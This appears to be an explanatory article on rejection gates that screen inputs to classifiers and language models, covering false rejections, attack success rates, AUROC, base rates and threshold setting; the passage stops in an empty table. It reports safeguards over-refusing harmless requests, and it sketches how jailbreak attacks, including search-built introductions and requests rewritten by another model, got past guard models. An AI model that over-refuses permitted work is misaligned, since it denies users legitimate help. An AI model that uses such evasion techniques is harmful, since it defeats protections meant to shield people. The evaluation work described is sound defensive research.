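# Rejection gates for deployed classifiers: false rejections, attack success and distribution shift

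## What is a rejection gate, and how can it fail?

A rejection gate is a detector that controls which inputs reach a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) or a language model. Operators use gates to block attacks, such as doctored images that fool a camera system or messages designed to get forbidden instructions from a chatbot. A gate can fail by rejecting legitimate inputs or by letting attacks through. A stricter gate lets fewer attacks through but rejects more legitimate inputs, and a gate that balanced these errors well in testing may no longer do so when the inputs it receives change.

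### From score to decision

Suppose someone sends a message to a company's chatbot. The gate computes a score for the message, which is higher the more suspicious the message looks, and compares it with a threshold that the operator set beforehand. If the score is above the threshold, the gate rejects the message and the language model never receives it. Otherwise, the model receives the message unchanged and answers as usual. In symbols, if s(x) is the score of an input x, t is the threshold and h is the model, the system returns "reject" when s(x) > t and h(x) otherwise.

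Shire and Kim (2026) study gates of this simple form in *PIDS-Bench*, a set of tests for detectors that guard language models. The detectors receive one piece of text at a time, keep no record of earlier requests and get no feedback from the language model. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this arrangement a separated rejector in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. An operator can add such a gate to an existing model without retraining the model, and the model does not run on rejected inputs. But because the gate uses no information from the model, it often cannot tell which inputs the model will get wrong.

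Some gates do use activity inside the model, such as the image gate in *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017), which reads several inner layers of the neural network it protects. The system classifies an image only if the gate finds no sign of attack. The paper also explains why an operator might prefer rejection to a classifier that answers correctly despite the attack. If the attacker took the image from a private collection and is the only one to receive the answer, a correct answer helps nobody. It matters only when an honest person submitted the image and an honest person gets the result. Rejecting the image then harms an honest person, but it at least alerts the operator that an attack is under way.

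### What rejection means in practice

The bluntest response is to refuse the input and show the user only an error message. Mail filters and antivirus programs often use quarantine instead, which keeps an item out of reach until somebody releases or deletes it, so a wrong decision causes a delay and takes some staff time. Other systems send the input to a human reviewer or take a cautious action. Miller and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects an attack on its image recognition, pulls over and waits for instructions. Similarly, a hospital can take a new scan rather than diagnose from a suspect one.

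A single product can respond to flagged requests in several ways. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of its Claude language models, explains that certain flagged requests about hacking go to an older, less capable model, with a notice to the user. If users turn this fallback off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can resume it by editing the message. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger them. In some categories, the company charges for a request even if it blocks it before the answer begins.

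A gate can also send a rejected input to a second detector instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a small amount of computing is used to screen all traffic with a first detector, which sends whatever it flags to a stronger one. The first detector can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because each alarm only leads to some extra computing. Over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

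According to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a wrong rejection that reaches the user interrupts work, lowers trust in the safeguard and adds needless operating expense. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a language model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing, but an input that the gate blocks never reaches the model.

How many false rejections an operator should tolerate depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this choice because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, but acknowledges that it frustrated legitimate users. Life-science organisations that do legitimate research can apply for verification to get looser safeguards.

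### Unsure, unfamiliar or hostile

Systems that decline to answer long predate the study of attacks on classifiers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces them to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, where the problem was illegible letters rather than attackers. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) later described the best possible rejection rule and how errors and rejections are related under it.

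For two classes, the rule follows from comparing expected losses. Let p be the probability that the input belongs to the positive class. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, with c below one half. The expected loss is then 1 − p for answering "positive", p for answering "negative", and c for rejecting. The choice with the smallest expected loss is "positive" when p is above 1 − c, "negative" when p is below c, and rejection in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers "positive" only if it is more than 80% sure. This is the reject option in its original sense, and it deals with ambiguity. More training data will not always remove the ambiguity, since two classes may overlap, such as when a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9.

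A second reason to reject an input is that it resembles nothing in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call this novelty rejection. A classifier may give such an input a confident but worthless answer. Broken sensors and gradual changes in the world produce these inputs. The survey also includes deliberately misleading inputs, which makes novelty rejection relevant to security.

A gate against attacks has a different job, because an attack need not be ambiguous or novel. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong and submits it repeatedly. A rejection rule fixed before the attack, without using the incoming traffic, cannot stop the repeats once that input gets through. Many unusual inputs also come from honest users, and a gate that treats unusual inputs as attacks will reject them.

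Attacks differ by the system they target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. The change to an image may be too small to see. A malware gate has to recognise the harmful program itself, which its makers may also have altered to escape detection. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user tries to get around the restrictions on a language model's output. A prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with the designer's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the model will later read.

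### Two error rates and one threshold

The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the gate rejects. A clean input is a legitimate one that no attacker has made or altered. Most detection papers call the FRR the false-positive rate, since a "positive" there is an alarm. But Miller and colleagues, discussing biometric access, use "false positive" for an intruder the system wrongly admits.

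The detection rate is the share of attacks that the gate rejects, and the miss rate is the share it accepts. A missed attack can still fail, because the model behind the gate may resist it. If a gate misses 10% of attacks and the model resists half of those, the attack success rate is 5%. Shire and Kim, who test detectors in isolation, count every miss as a successful attack, so "attack success" figures from different papers do not always measure the same thing.

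Raising the threshold reduces false rejections but misses more attacks. Suppose the scores of clean inputs and attacks form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 10. The clean curve is centred at 20 and the attack curve at 56, and their tails overlap. The FRR is the area under the clean curve to the right of the threshold, and the miss rate is the area under the attack curve to the left of it.

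| Threshold | False rejection rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.9% | 0.5% |
| 38 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 43 | 1.1% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 27.4% |

Sliding the threshold to the right shrinks the area of false rejections and enlarges the area of misses. No position improves both. For that the operator needs a better detector, one that pushes the curves further apart. (A common measure of how far apart they are is AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random clean input. It involves no threshold.)

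Operators of real gates openly choose how many false rejections to accept in order to stop more attacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through. After outside researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging requests.

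In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic attributes the drop to the classifier better distinguishing harmless from risky questions, and reports that the new version still generally catches the risky ones. But it gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from better separation and how much from a looser boundary.

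### When traffic stops resembling the test data

An operator sets the threshold on a sample of inputs and then applies it to traffic that may differ from the sample. This difference is called distribution shift.

Clean inputs may change. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans made before 2019. Its training data contain no cases of COVID-19, but later scans showing the disease come from real patients and have not been tampered with. Attacks may change too, as when spammers keep varying explicit images to get past a filter, sometimes just by laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture. The meaning of a label may change while the inputs stay the same. If a legislature redefines which images are illegal, a gate that enforces the old definition will be wrong about some of them. Finally, the mix of clean and malicious inputs may change, as when a phishing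 campaign multiplies the malicious share of a company's mail for a week.

A shift in clean inputs or attacks moves the score curves, and the remedy depends on how they move. Suppose the gate in the table has its threshold at 43, and a new message format adds 10 points to every score, clean or malicious. The FRR rises from 1.1% to 9.7%. Moving the threshold to 53 restores the old rates exactly, so nothing else about the gate needs fixing.

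Suppose instead that the average score of clean inputs rises from 20 to 40 while the average for attacks stays at 56. The FRR at the old threshold becomes 38%. Raising the threshold to 63 brings the FRR back to 1.1%, but the gate then misses 76% of attacks. This is lost separation, where the scores of clean inputs and attacks overlap too much for any threshold to work.

### Why most rejections can be wrong

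If only the proportion of attacks among the inputs changes, the false rejection rate (FRR) and the detection rate stay the same at every threshold, but the share of rejected inputs that are attacks can change greatly.

Take 1,000,000 inputs, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are attacks. Let the gate have an FRR of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, close to the threshold of 43 in the table. It rejects 900 of the attacks. It also rejects 1% of the 999,000 clean inputs, which is 9,990. Of its 10,890 rejections only 900 are right, or about 8%. In general, if attacks make up a share p of the traffic, D is the detection rate and F the FRR, the share of rejections that are right (the precision) is

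pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

When p is small, clean inputs account for most of the sum. Catching every attack would raise the precision in this example only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the FRR to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. If attacks made up 10% of the traffic, the original gate's precision would be 91%.

Whether 8% is acceptable again depends on what a rejection involves. The gate in the example makes about eleven false rejections for every attack it stops. That may be acceptable if a false rejection means an answer from a slightly weaker model and an attack means serious harm. It is much harder to justify if each rejection locks a customer's account or takes an analyst an afternoon to review.

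People who overlook how rare attacks are commit the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for programs that monitor computer networks for break-ins. In its hypothetical example, a site produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if the program flags every one of those records, only about two-thirds of its alarms are correct at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only around 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson expected staff to soon learn to ignore such alarms, including the real ones. He based this on studies of operators in power stations and factories, since he had no experiments from computer security.

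Detectors for language-model systems can also raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools. One detector has a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks make up 2% of cases. When they make up 0.1%, its calculated precision is 0.4%, or one correct alert in 250.

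Precision also depends on the kind of clean input. With the same 2% share of attacks, the detector's precision is 11.7% when all the other inputs are ordinary harmless ones, and 3.9% when they are all harmless inputs that are hard to tell from attacks. Two operators with the same detector, threshold and share of attacks could therefore see a threefold difference in how often an alert is correct.

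## How should the two errors be measured together?

The two error rates only make sense together, because a gate can detect every attack by rejecting every input, or avoid all false rejections by accepting every input. Some common ways of combining the rates make a weak gate look strong.

### One pair of rates, many names

Names for the two rates differ between fields and depend on whether "positive" means an attack that the gate catches or a clean input that it accepts.

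| Quantity | "Positive" = attack | "Positive" = clean input | Biometrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate (clean inputs rejected) | False-positive rate | 1 − true-positive rate | BPCER |
| Detection rate (attacks rejected) | True-positive rate, recall | 1 − false-positive rate | 1 − APCER |
| Miss rate (attacks accepted) | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | APCER |

The biometric terms come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing how well systems such as face and fingerprint readers detect fakes. BPCER stands for bona fide presentation classification error rate, and APCER for attack presentation classification error rate.

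In work on image classifiers, "positive" often means a clean input. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy at "TPR-95", a threshold that rejects at most 5% of the inputs the classifier gets right. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) uses a true-positive rate of 99%, so the gate rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. That rate is measured only on clean images, and mistaking it for a detection rate would wrongly suggest that the gate catches nearly all attacks.

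### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC measures how well scores separate attacks from clean inputs. It is popular because it needs no threshold, but an operator has to pick one, and a high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at a false rejection rate that users would tolerate.

Suppose the scores of clean inputs and attacks form two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to d = 2.33. A gate that rejects only 1% of clean inputs needs a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the clean centre. This is also the centre of the attack curve, so the gate catches only half of the attacks.

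| False rejection rate | Threshold, in standard deviations above the clean centre | Detection rate at an AUROC of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 75% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 22% |

Catching 90% of attacks at an FRR of 1% would take an AUROC of about 0.995.

If the scores do not form bell curves, AUROC is even less informative. A gate that scores 5% of clean inputs above every attack and the rest below every attack has an AUROC of 0.95, yet it catches no attacks at an FRR of 1%. A gate that catches 90% of attacks with no false rejections and scores the remaining attacks no differently from clean inputs also has an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC averages the detection rate over every FRR from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1%, where many operators want to run their gates, contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC.

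Real detectors have the same problem. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt-injection detectors on about 24,000 inputs. The detectors included two existing ones, PromptGuard and InjecGuard, and small FLAN-T5 language models that the researchers trained for the task.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% FRR | Detection at 0.1% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
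| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| FLAN-T5-base | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |

FLAN-T5-small has a higher AUROC than InjecGuard and PromptGuard but catches fewer attacks than either. If its scores were bell-shaped, its AUROC of 0.942 would imply a detection rate of about 46% at an FRR of 1%, six times what Jacob and colleagues measured. InjecGuard catches more attacks than PromptGuard at an FRR of 1% but fewer at 0.1%, and the order of FLAN-T5-base and FLAN-T5-large also reverses. Which of two such detectors is better therefore depends on how many false rejections are acceptable.

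### Detection at a fixed false rejection rate

A more useful test therefore fixes the false rejection rate (FRR) first. The tester runs the gate on clean inputs, sets the threshold so that it rejects 1% of them, and reports the share of attacks rejected at that threshold. Stutz and colleagues choose this approach over AUROC. They argue that rejecting a significant fraction of clean images is unacceptable, so a detector's performance at high FRRs is irrelevant.

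Papers report detection at different fixed false rejection rates (FRRs). *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses FRRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, while Jacob and colleagues use rates from 1% down to 0.05%. At its default threshold, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of their attacks and rejected 2.9% of clean inputs. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would accept blocking 3% of harmless use. Anthropic's two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a twentieth of the 1% that many papers treat as strict.

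Some detectors cannot reach a very low FRR. If 0.1% of clean inputs share the highest possible score, any threshold must either reject all of them or accept every input. One version of the PromptShield detector caught 31.5% of attacks at an FRR of 0.1%, but had no usable threshold for an FRR of 0.05%.

An FRR also depends on what counts as one input. An AI agent may read many emails, records and web pages during a task, and one false rejection can stop the whole task. If a gate wrongly rejects 1% of such items independently, it will interrupt 18% of tasks that involve 20 items. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured both rates for fifteen detectors on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The detector PIGuard, at its default threshold, flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, including the message "Password updated." Those false alarms would have stopped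 59.8% of the tasks, even though the tasks averaged only 3.5 outputs each.

### One figure per attack family

An average detection rate depends on the mix of attacks the researcher chose for the test, but a real attacker can use whichever kind works best. Biometric testers therefore calculate APCER separately for each type of fake, such as a printed photograph or a silicone mask.

Liu found very large differences between test sets. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code questions with planted instructions, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

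| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

All these detection rates are at an FRR of 1%. PIGuard's average is 50%, which doesn't show that it misses almost every attack on AgentDojo. Liu also found that InjecGuard returned the same scores as PIGuard on every input tried, so PIGuard's results here, which range from 2% to 95%, are for the same detector that caught 20.4% of attacks in the PromptShield test.

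The clean inputs also differ between the three sets, and Liu set a new threshold for each set. An operator who uses one threshold for all kinds of traffic would get different figures. Like Jacob and colleagues, Liu set the thresholds on the same clean inputs used in the test, which favours the detectors.

Differences within a single set of requests can be just as large. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability. They disguised 100 harmful requests by adding either the same odd string of characters to the end of each or fluent sentences to the start. The filter rejected all 100 with the odd string and none with the fluent sentences. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found detectors with a high AUROC that missed nearly all attacks from one family. They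 recommend reporting detection for each family at a fixed low FRR.

### Robust error with detection

Detection rates measure only the gate, so researchers often evaluate the gate and the classifier as one system. If the gate misses an attack on an image classifier, the attack does no harm as long as the classifier still recognises the image. Pang and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classifiers trained to resist attacks correctly label more than half of the attacked images.

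Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a suitable measure and uses it in a proof about the limits of detection. Let f(x) be the output of the whole system, which is either a class or "reject", let y be the correct class, and let ε be the largest alteration the attacker may make. The system fails on an example if

- f(x) is not y, so that it misclassifies or rejects the clean version, or
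- some x′ within distance ε of x produces an f(x′) that is neither y nor "reject", so that the gate accepts an altered version and the classifier gets it wrong.

Robust error with detection is the share of examples on which the system fails. Suppose the classifier gets 30 of 1,000 images wrong without any attack, and the gate rejects another 20 clean ones. If an attacker can alter 150 of the other 950 images so that they fool the system, the robust error with detection is 20%. Rejecting a clean image has to count as a failure, because otherwise a gate that rejects everything would have an error of zero.

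Stutz and colleagues use a slightly different measure that excludes an image if the gate rejects every version of it. If the gate rejects every version of 100 out of 1,000 images, and an attacker fools the system on 90 of the remaining 900, the error rate is 10% by their measure and at least 19% by Tramèr's. Rejecting more images could lower the error rate by their measure, so they first fix the share of clean images that the gate may reject.

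Both measures depend on whether any allowed alteration works, but a tester can only try some of them, so a measured error is a lower bound. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Stutz and colleagues attacked their own system with seven methods and 84 restarts in total. The most successful single run gave an error of 23.6%. When they took the worst result for each image across all runs, the error rose to 39.1%.

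### The cost of rejecting a harmless alteration

Robust error with detection never counts rejecting an altered image as an error, however small the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that such rejections can cause problems. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign that it could have read correctly, a person may have to take over.

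They show the problem on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested CCAT, a system by Stutz and colleagues that rejects images the classifier is unsure about. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with detection (one minus the robust error with detection) was 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02.

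Chen and colleagues' alternative counts rejection as an error when the alteration is small. The tester picks a number α between 0 and 1. The system must give the correct class for alterations up to αε, but may also reject larger ones, up to ε. At α = 0 this is the same as robust error with detection, and at α = 1 rejection always counts as an error. Chen and colleagues recommend plotting the error for every α, since applications differ in how much alteration they should tolerate.

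On MNIST with ε = 0.4, CCAT's error is 24.5% at α = 0 and 99.4% at α = 0.05. At α = 0.05, the system has to correctly classify images changed by up to 0.02. Chen and colleagues also built their own system, which rejects an image if it finds a very similar one that the classifier labels differently. Its error rises only from 9.6% at α = 0 to 9.7% at α = 0.05.

The penalty for a rejection can also fall gradually as alterations grow. If r is the size of the alteration, one option is a penalty of (1 − r/ε)^t, which is 1 for a clean image and 0 for the largest allowed alteration, and falls faster when t is higher. The choice of penalty can change which system looks best. Against the type of attack used in training, the system by Chen and colleagues has a loss of 0.039 on MNIST when rejecting altered images carries no penalty, compared with 0.084 for an older method that rejects low-confidence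 images. With the gradual penalty and t = 2, the older method has the lower loss, at 0.097 against 0.133.

Whether the objection applies depends on who submits the altered image. It is reasonable to assume that rejection does no harm in the case Miller and colleagues describe, where only the attacker sees the answer. But when someone has tampered with a road sign, the driver suffers the consequences of the rejection. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could exploit a system that rejects images with tiny changes.

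### Passing the gate and achieving the aim

There is no agreed measure of the distance between a harmless request and a jailbreak, so tests of language-model safeguards usually run a list of attacks and count how many work. An attack that passes the gate may still fail. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards against jailbreaks, therefore reports the share of attacks that the gate accepts, or "pass guardrail rate", separately from the attack success rate. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports both rates and the FRR.

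A gate can also reject many attacks without protecting anyone, if the model would have refused them anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several safeguards on Llama-2, an open language model that refuses readily, running 800 attack prompts against each. One safeguard, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, rejected 514 of them, or 64%. But attacks succeeded on almost exactly the same prompts with this safeguard as with none (a correlation of 0.965). A simpler check for unusual text rejected only 295 prompts, but these included attacks that would have succeeded, and the correlation fell to 0.520.

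Their main experiment used Vicuna-7B, an open model that is easier to attack. For each of 100 harmful requests, a search program combined sentences from a fixed list into an introduction that made the model likely to comply, taking account of the safeguard in place. The researchers ran the search three times. The attacks succeeded 74% of the time without a safeguard and 3% of the time with a guard model, a separate language model trained to spot harmful prompts and responses. Of the six other safeguards, five made no measurable difference and the sixth reduced attack success to 65%.

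The guard model was much less effective against a second attack, in which another language model read Vicuna's replies and rewrote the request. This attack succeeded 22% of the time without the guard model and 19% of the time with it. It tried only 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search program. That difference can explain why it did worse against the unprotected model, but not why it got past the guard model six times as often. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute that to the rewriting, which led the guard model to classify the requests as harmless. The 3% success rate with the guard model is therefore a result for one attack on one model, and a test using only the second attack would have made the guard model look nearly useless.

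False rejections can also be measured for the gate alone or for the whole system, because a language model refuses some harmless requests by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed count every harmless request that goes unanswered, whatever the cause. On 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, adding the guard model raised refusals from 8% for Vicuna alone to 26%. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, it raised them from 16% to 35%. These prompts are harder than everyday traffic, but the guard model that cut attack success from 74% to 3% also made the system refuse considerably more of them.

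### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Researchers usually use another language model, called a grader, to judge whether a response is harmful. Graders are safety-trained too, and sometimes refuse to assess harmful text. In the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A careless script might record those refusals as failed attacks, but the 240 responses were long and detailed, and a second grader from another developer judged 167 of them to be successful attacks.

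Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for the configurations in which the main attack often succeeded. The unprotected model's attack success rate would have been 66% instead of 74%. The guard model's rate would have stayed at 3%, because it blocked nearly all of the attacks before there was a harmful response to judge. The guard model would therefore have looked less useful than it was.

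Besides refusals, the grader's verdicts are a source of error. When the researchers gave the grader the same response twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of cases. One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts and found 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 found by the automated graders. That sample deliberately contained many difficult cases, and using the human labels raised measured attack success by at most 6 points for any safeguard. Errors of this size cannot account for the gap between 74% and 3%, but they could easily reverse the order of two safeguards that differ by a few points.

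### Measuring the whole system

Operators often use several safeguards together, and testing each one separately can underestimate how often attacks get past all of them. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six safeguards other than the guard model all at once, 57% of attacks succeeded. The separate tests had predicted 47%, the share of requests on which all six failed individually.

The estimate for harmless requests was also too low. In individual tests, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards. Together, the safeguards refused 83, including 23 that none had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and in combination they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

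## How is the threshold chosen, and what does held-out data guarantee?

An operator sets the threshold using held-out inputs, which were not used to train the gate. One common procedure uses only clean inputs and sets the threshold to give a chosen false rejection rate (FRR). Another also uses labelled attacks and picks the threshold with the best results. Both procedures measure the gate's error rates on a sample, and the rates on real traffic can be higher even if the traffic comes from the same source.

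### Setting the threshold from clean inputs

The quantile rule starts from a target FRR, α, and works as follows.

1. Collect n clean inputs that took no part in training.
2. Compute the gate's score for each input and sort the scores.
3. Place the threshold so that a share α of the scores lies above it.

With 500 clean inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 26th-highest score, and the gate rejects the 25 inputs above it.

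*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used this rule for a detector that protects image classifiers. The detector makes a simplified copy of each image, for example with fewer colours or smoothed details, and runs the classifier on both versions. The classifier usually gives nearly the same answer for both versions of an ordinary image, but an attack often depends on fine detail that the simplification destroys, so the answers differ. The score is the sum of the differences between the two sets of class probabilities and ranges from 0 (identical answers) to 2 (complete disagreement). If there are several simplified copies, the detector uses the highest score.

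Xu and colleagues used half of their legitimate images to set a threshold that kept the false rejection rate at or below 5%, then measured the false rejection and detection rates on the held-out half. Their detection rate includes only attacks that fooled the classifier.

| Images | Threshold | False rejection rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 3.98% | 98.15% |
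| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.1402 | 4.93% | 84.53% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.2128 | 8.33% | 85.94% |

The MNIST threshold is about 400 times lower than the others because simplifying a handwritten digit hardly affects the classifier's answer. A threshold that suits one kind of image can therefore be useless for another. On ImageNet, the false rejection rate missed its target by 3.3 percentage points. Each half contained only about 450 legitimate images, so chance alone would typically cause a gap of about 1.5 points, which makes a gap of 3.3 points unusual but possible.

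The rule does not use attacks, so the threshold does not depend on which attacks the operator knows. Xu and colleagues did, however, use attacks to choose which simplifications to combine. They tried several combinations and reported the one that detected the most attacks, so the detection rates in the table are somewhat optimistic.

They decided against the usual practice of picking the threshold with the highest accuracy. Most real inputs are legitimate, so they considered a detector with many false alarms useless for many security tasks, even if its accuracy was high.

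### Searching with labelled attacks

Grid search needs a held-out set that contains both clean inputs and attacks, with correct labels.

1. List the candidate thresholds.
2. Compute the FRR and the detection rate at each one.
3. Discard candidates that break a fixed limit, such as an FRR above 1%.
4. Keep the remaining candidate that does best on a chosen measure.

The measure may be accuracy, the total loss from errors, or F1, which combines precision and the detection rate. If the gate catches A attacks, misses M and rejects R clean inputs, F1 is 2A / (2A + M + R). Correctly accepted clean inputs do not count towards F1.

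Searching for a single threshold takes little computation. The error rates change only where the threshold crosses the score of a held-out input, so trying each of those scores covers every possible result.

In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their company's detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks on 12,111 prompts from 16 public test sets. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with an FRR of at most 1%, and used it for all 16 sets. They also reported results for the threshold with the highest F1 regardless of FRR.

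| Threshold | F1 | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with FRR at most 1% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| Highest F1 without a limit | 98.7% | 98.9% | 4.2% |

Without the limit, the search would have produced a threshold that rejects four times as many clean prompts. The false rejection rate was still 2.7% with the limit on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that tests for excessive caution.

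F1 was higher with the looser limit on false rejections because a high share of the data was attacks. Goehausen and Sousa report that a detector that flags every prompt would have an F1 of 84.44%, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were attacks. If only 1% were attacks, the same error rates would give an F1 of 65% for the threshold with the limit and 32% for the one without it.

The best threshold also varied between parts of the data. In five repetitions, each holding out a different fifth of the prompts, the thresholds with the highest F1 were 0.65, 0.20, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. These values span nearly half of the scale from 0 to 1, although Goehausen and Sousa describe them as tightly clustered. F1 on the held-out fifths stayed between 98.48% and 98.68%, which suggests that F1 is nearly flat around its peak, so small differences in the data can change the chosen threshold substantially.

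### How the share of attacks moves the threshold

The effect of the mix is easiest to see with the bell-shaped scores from earlier, whose AUROC is 0.95. At the most accurate threshold, the number of clean inputs that a slight increase would save equals the number of extra attacks it would let through. If p is the share of attacks and d is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, the most accurate threshold lies

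d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

standard deviations above the clean centre. With equal numbers of attacks and clean inputs, the second term is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the two centres. As attacks become rarer, it moves up. The threshold with the highest F1 moves in the same direction, but less far.

| Share of attacks in the held-out set | FRR at highest accuracy | Detection at highest accuracy | FRR at highest F1 | Detection at highest F1 |
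|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 88% | 14% | 90% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 59% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.085% | 21% | 0.5% | 40% |

The detector is the same in every row. An operator who maximises accuracy on equal numbers of attacks and clean inputs, collected that way for convenience, will reject about one in eight legitimate users. Maximising accuracy on data containing a realistic 1% of attacks will reject almost no legitimate users but miss four attacks out of five. In that case the most accurate gate is right 99.1% of the time, compared with 99.0% for no gate.

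*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, gives a similar example in which the scores of two classes follow bell curves centered two standard deviations apart. When both classes are equally common, the most accurate threshold wrongly flags 15.9% of the first class. When the second class is twice as common as the first, the most accurate threshold moves and wrongly flags 25.7%. A threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the first class does not move, because it depends only on that class's scores.

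An operator can also weight each error by the harm it does. If a missed attack is c times as harmful as a false rejection, the formula above gives the threshold that minimizes expected harm once (1 − p)/p is replaced with (1 − p)/(pc). With 1% attacks and c = 99, the threshold returns to the halfway point, where the FRR is 12%. This makes the choice explicit, but it requires an estimate of how common attacks will be, which the operator may not have.

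A limit on the FRR removes the effect of the mix of attacks and legitimate inputs only if the search would otherwise choose a threshold with an FRR above that limit. In the example with equal numbers of each, accuracy and F1 both peak at an FRR far above 1%, so a 1% limit determines the threshold, and the gate catches half of the attacks. When attacks make up 1% of the inputs, the most accurate threshold already has an FRR well below the limit, so the gate still catches only 21% of them.

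### How many clean inputs are enough?

If a gate's true FRR is 1%, the chance that it accepts all n independent clean inputs is 0.99ⁿ, which falls just below 5% at n = 299. So if a gate with a fixed threshold rejects none of 299 clean inputs, the operator can be 95% confident that its FRR is below 1%. If it rejects a few, the operator needs a larger sample to reach the same conclusion.

| Clean inputs | Most rejections that still show an FRR below 1% | Measured FRR |
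|---|---|---|
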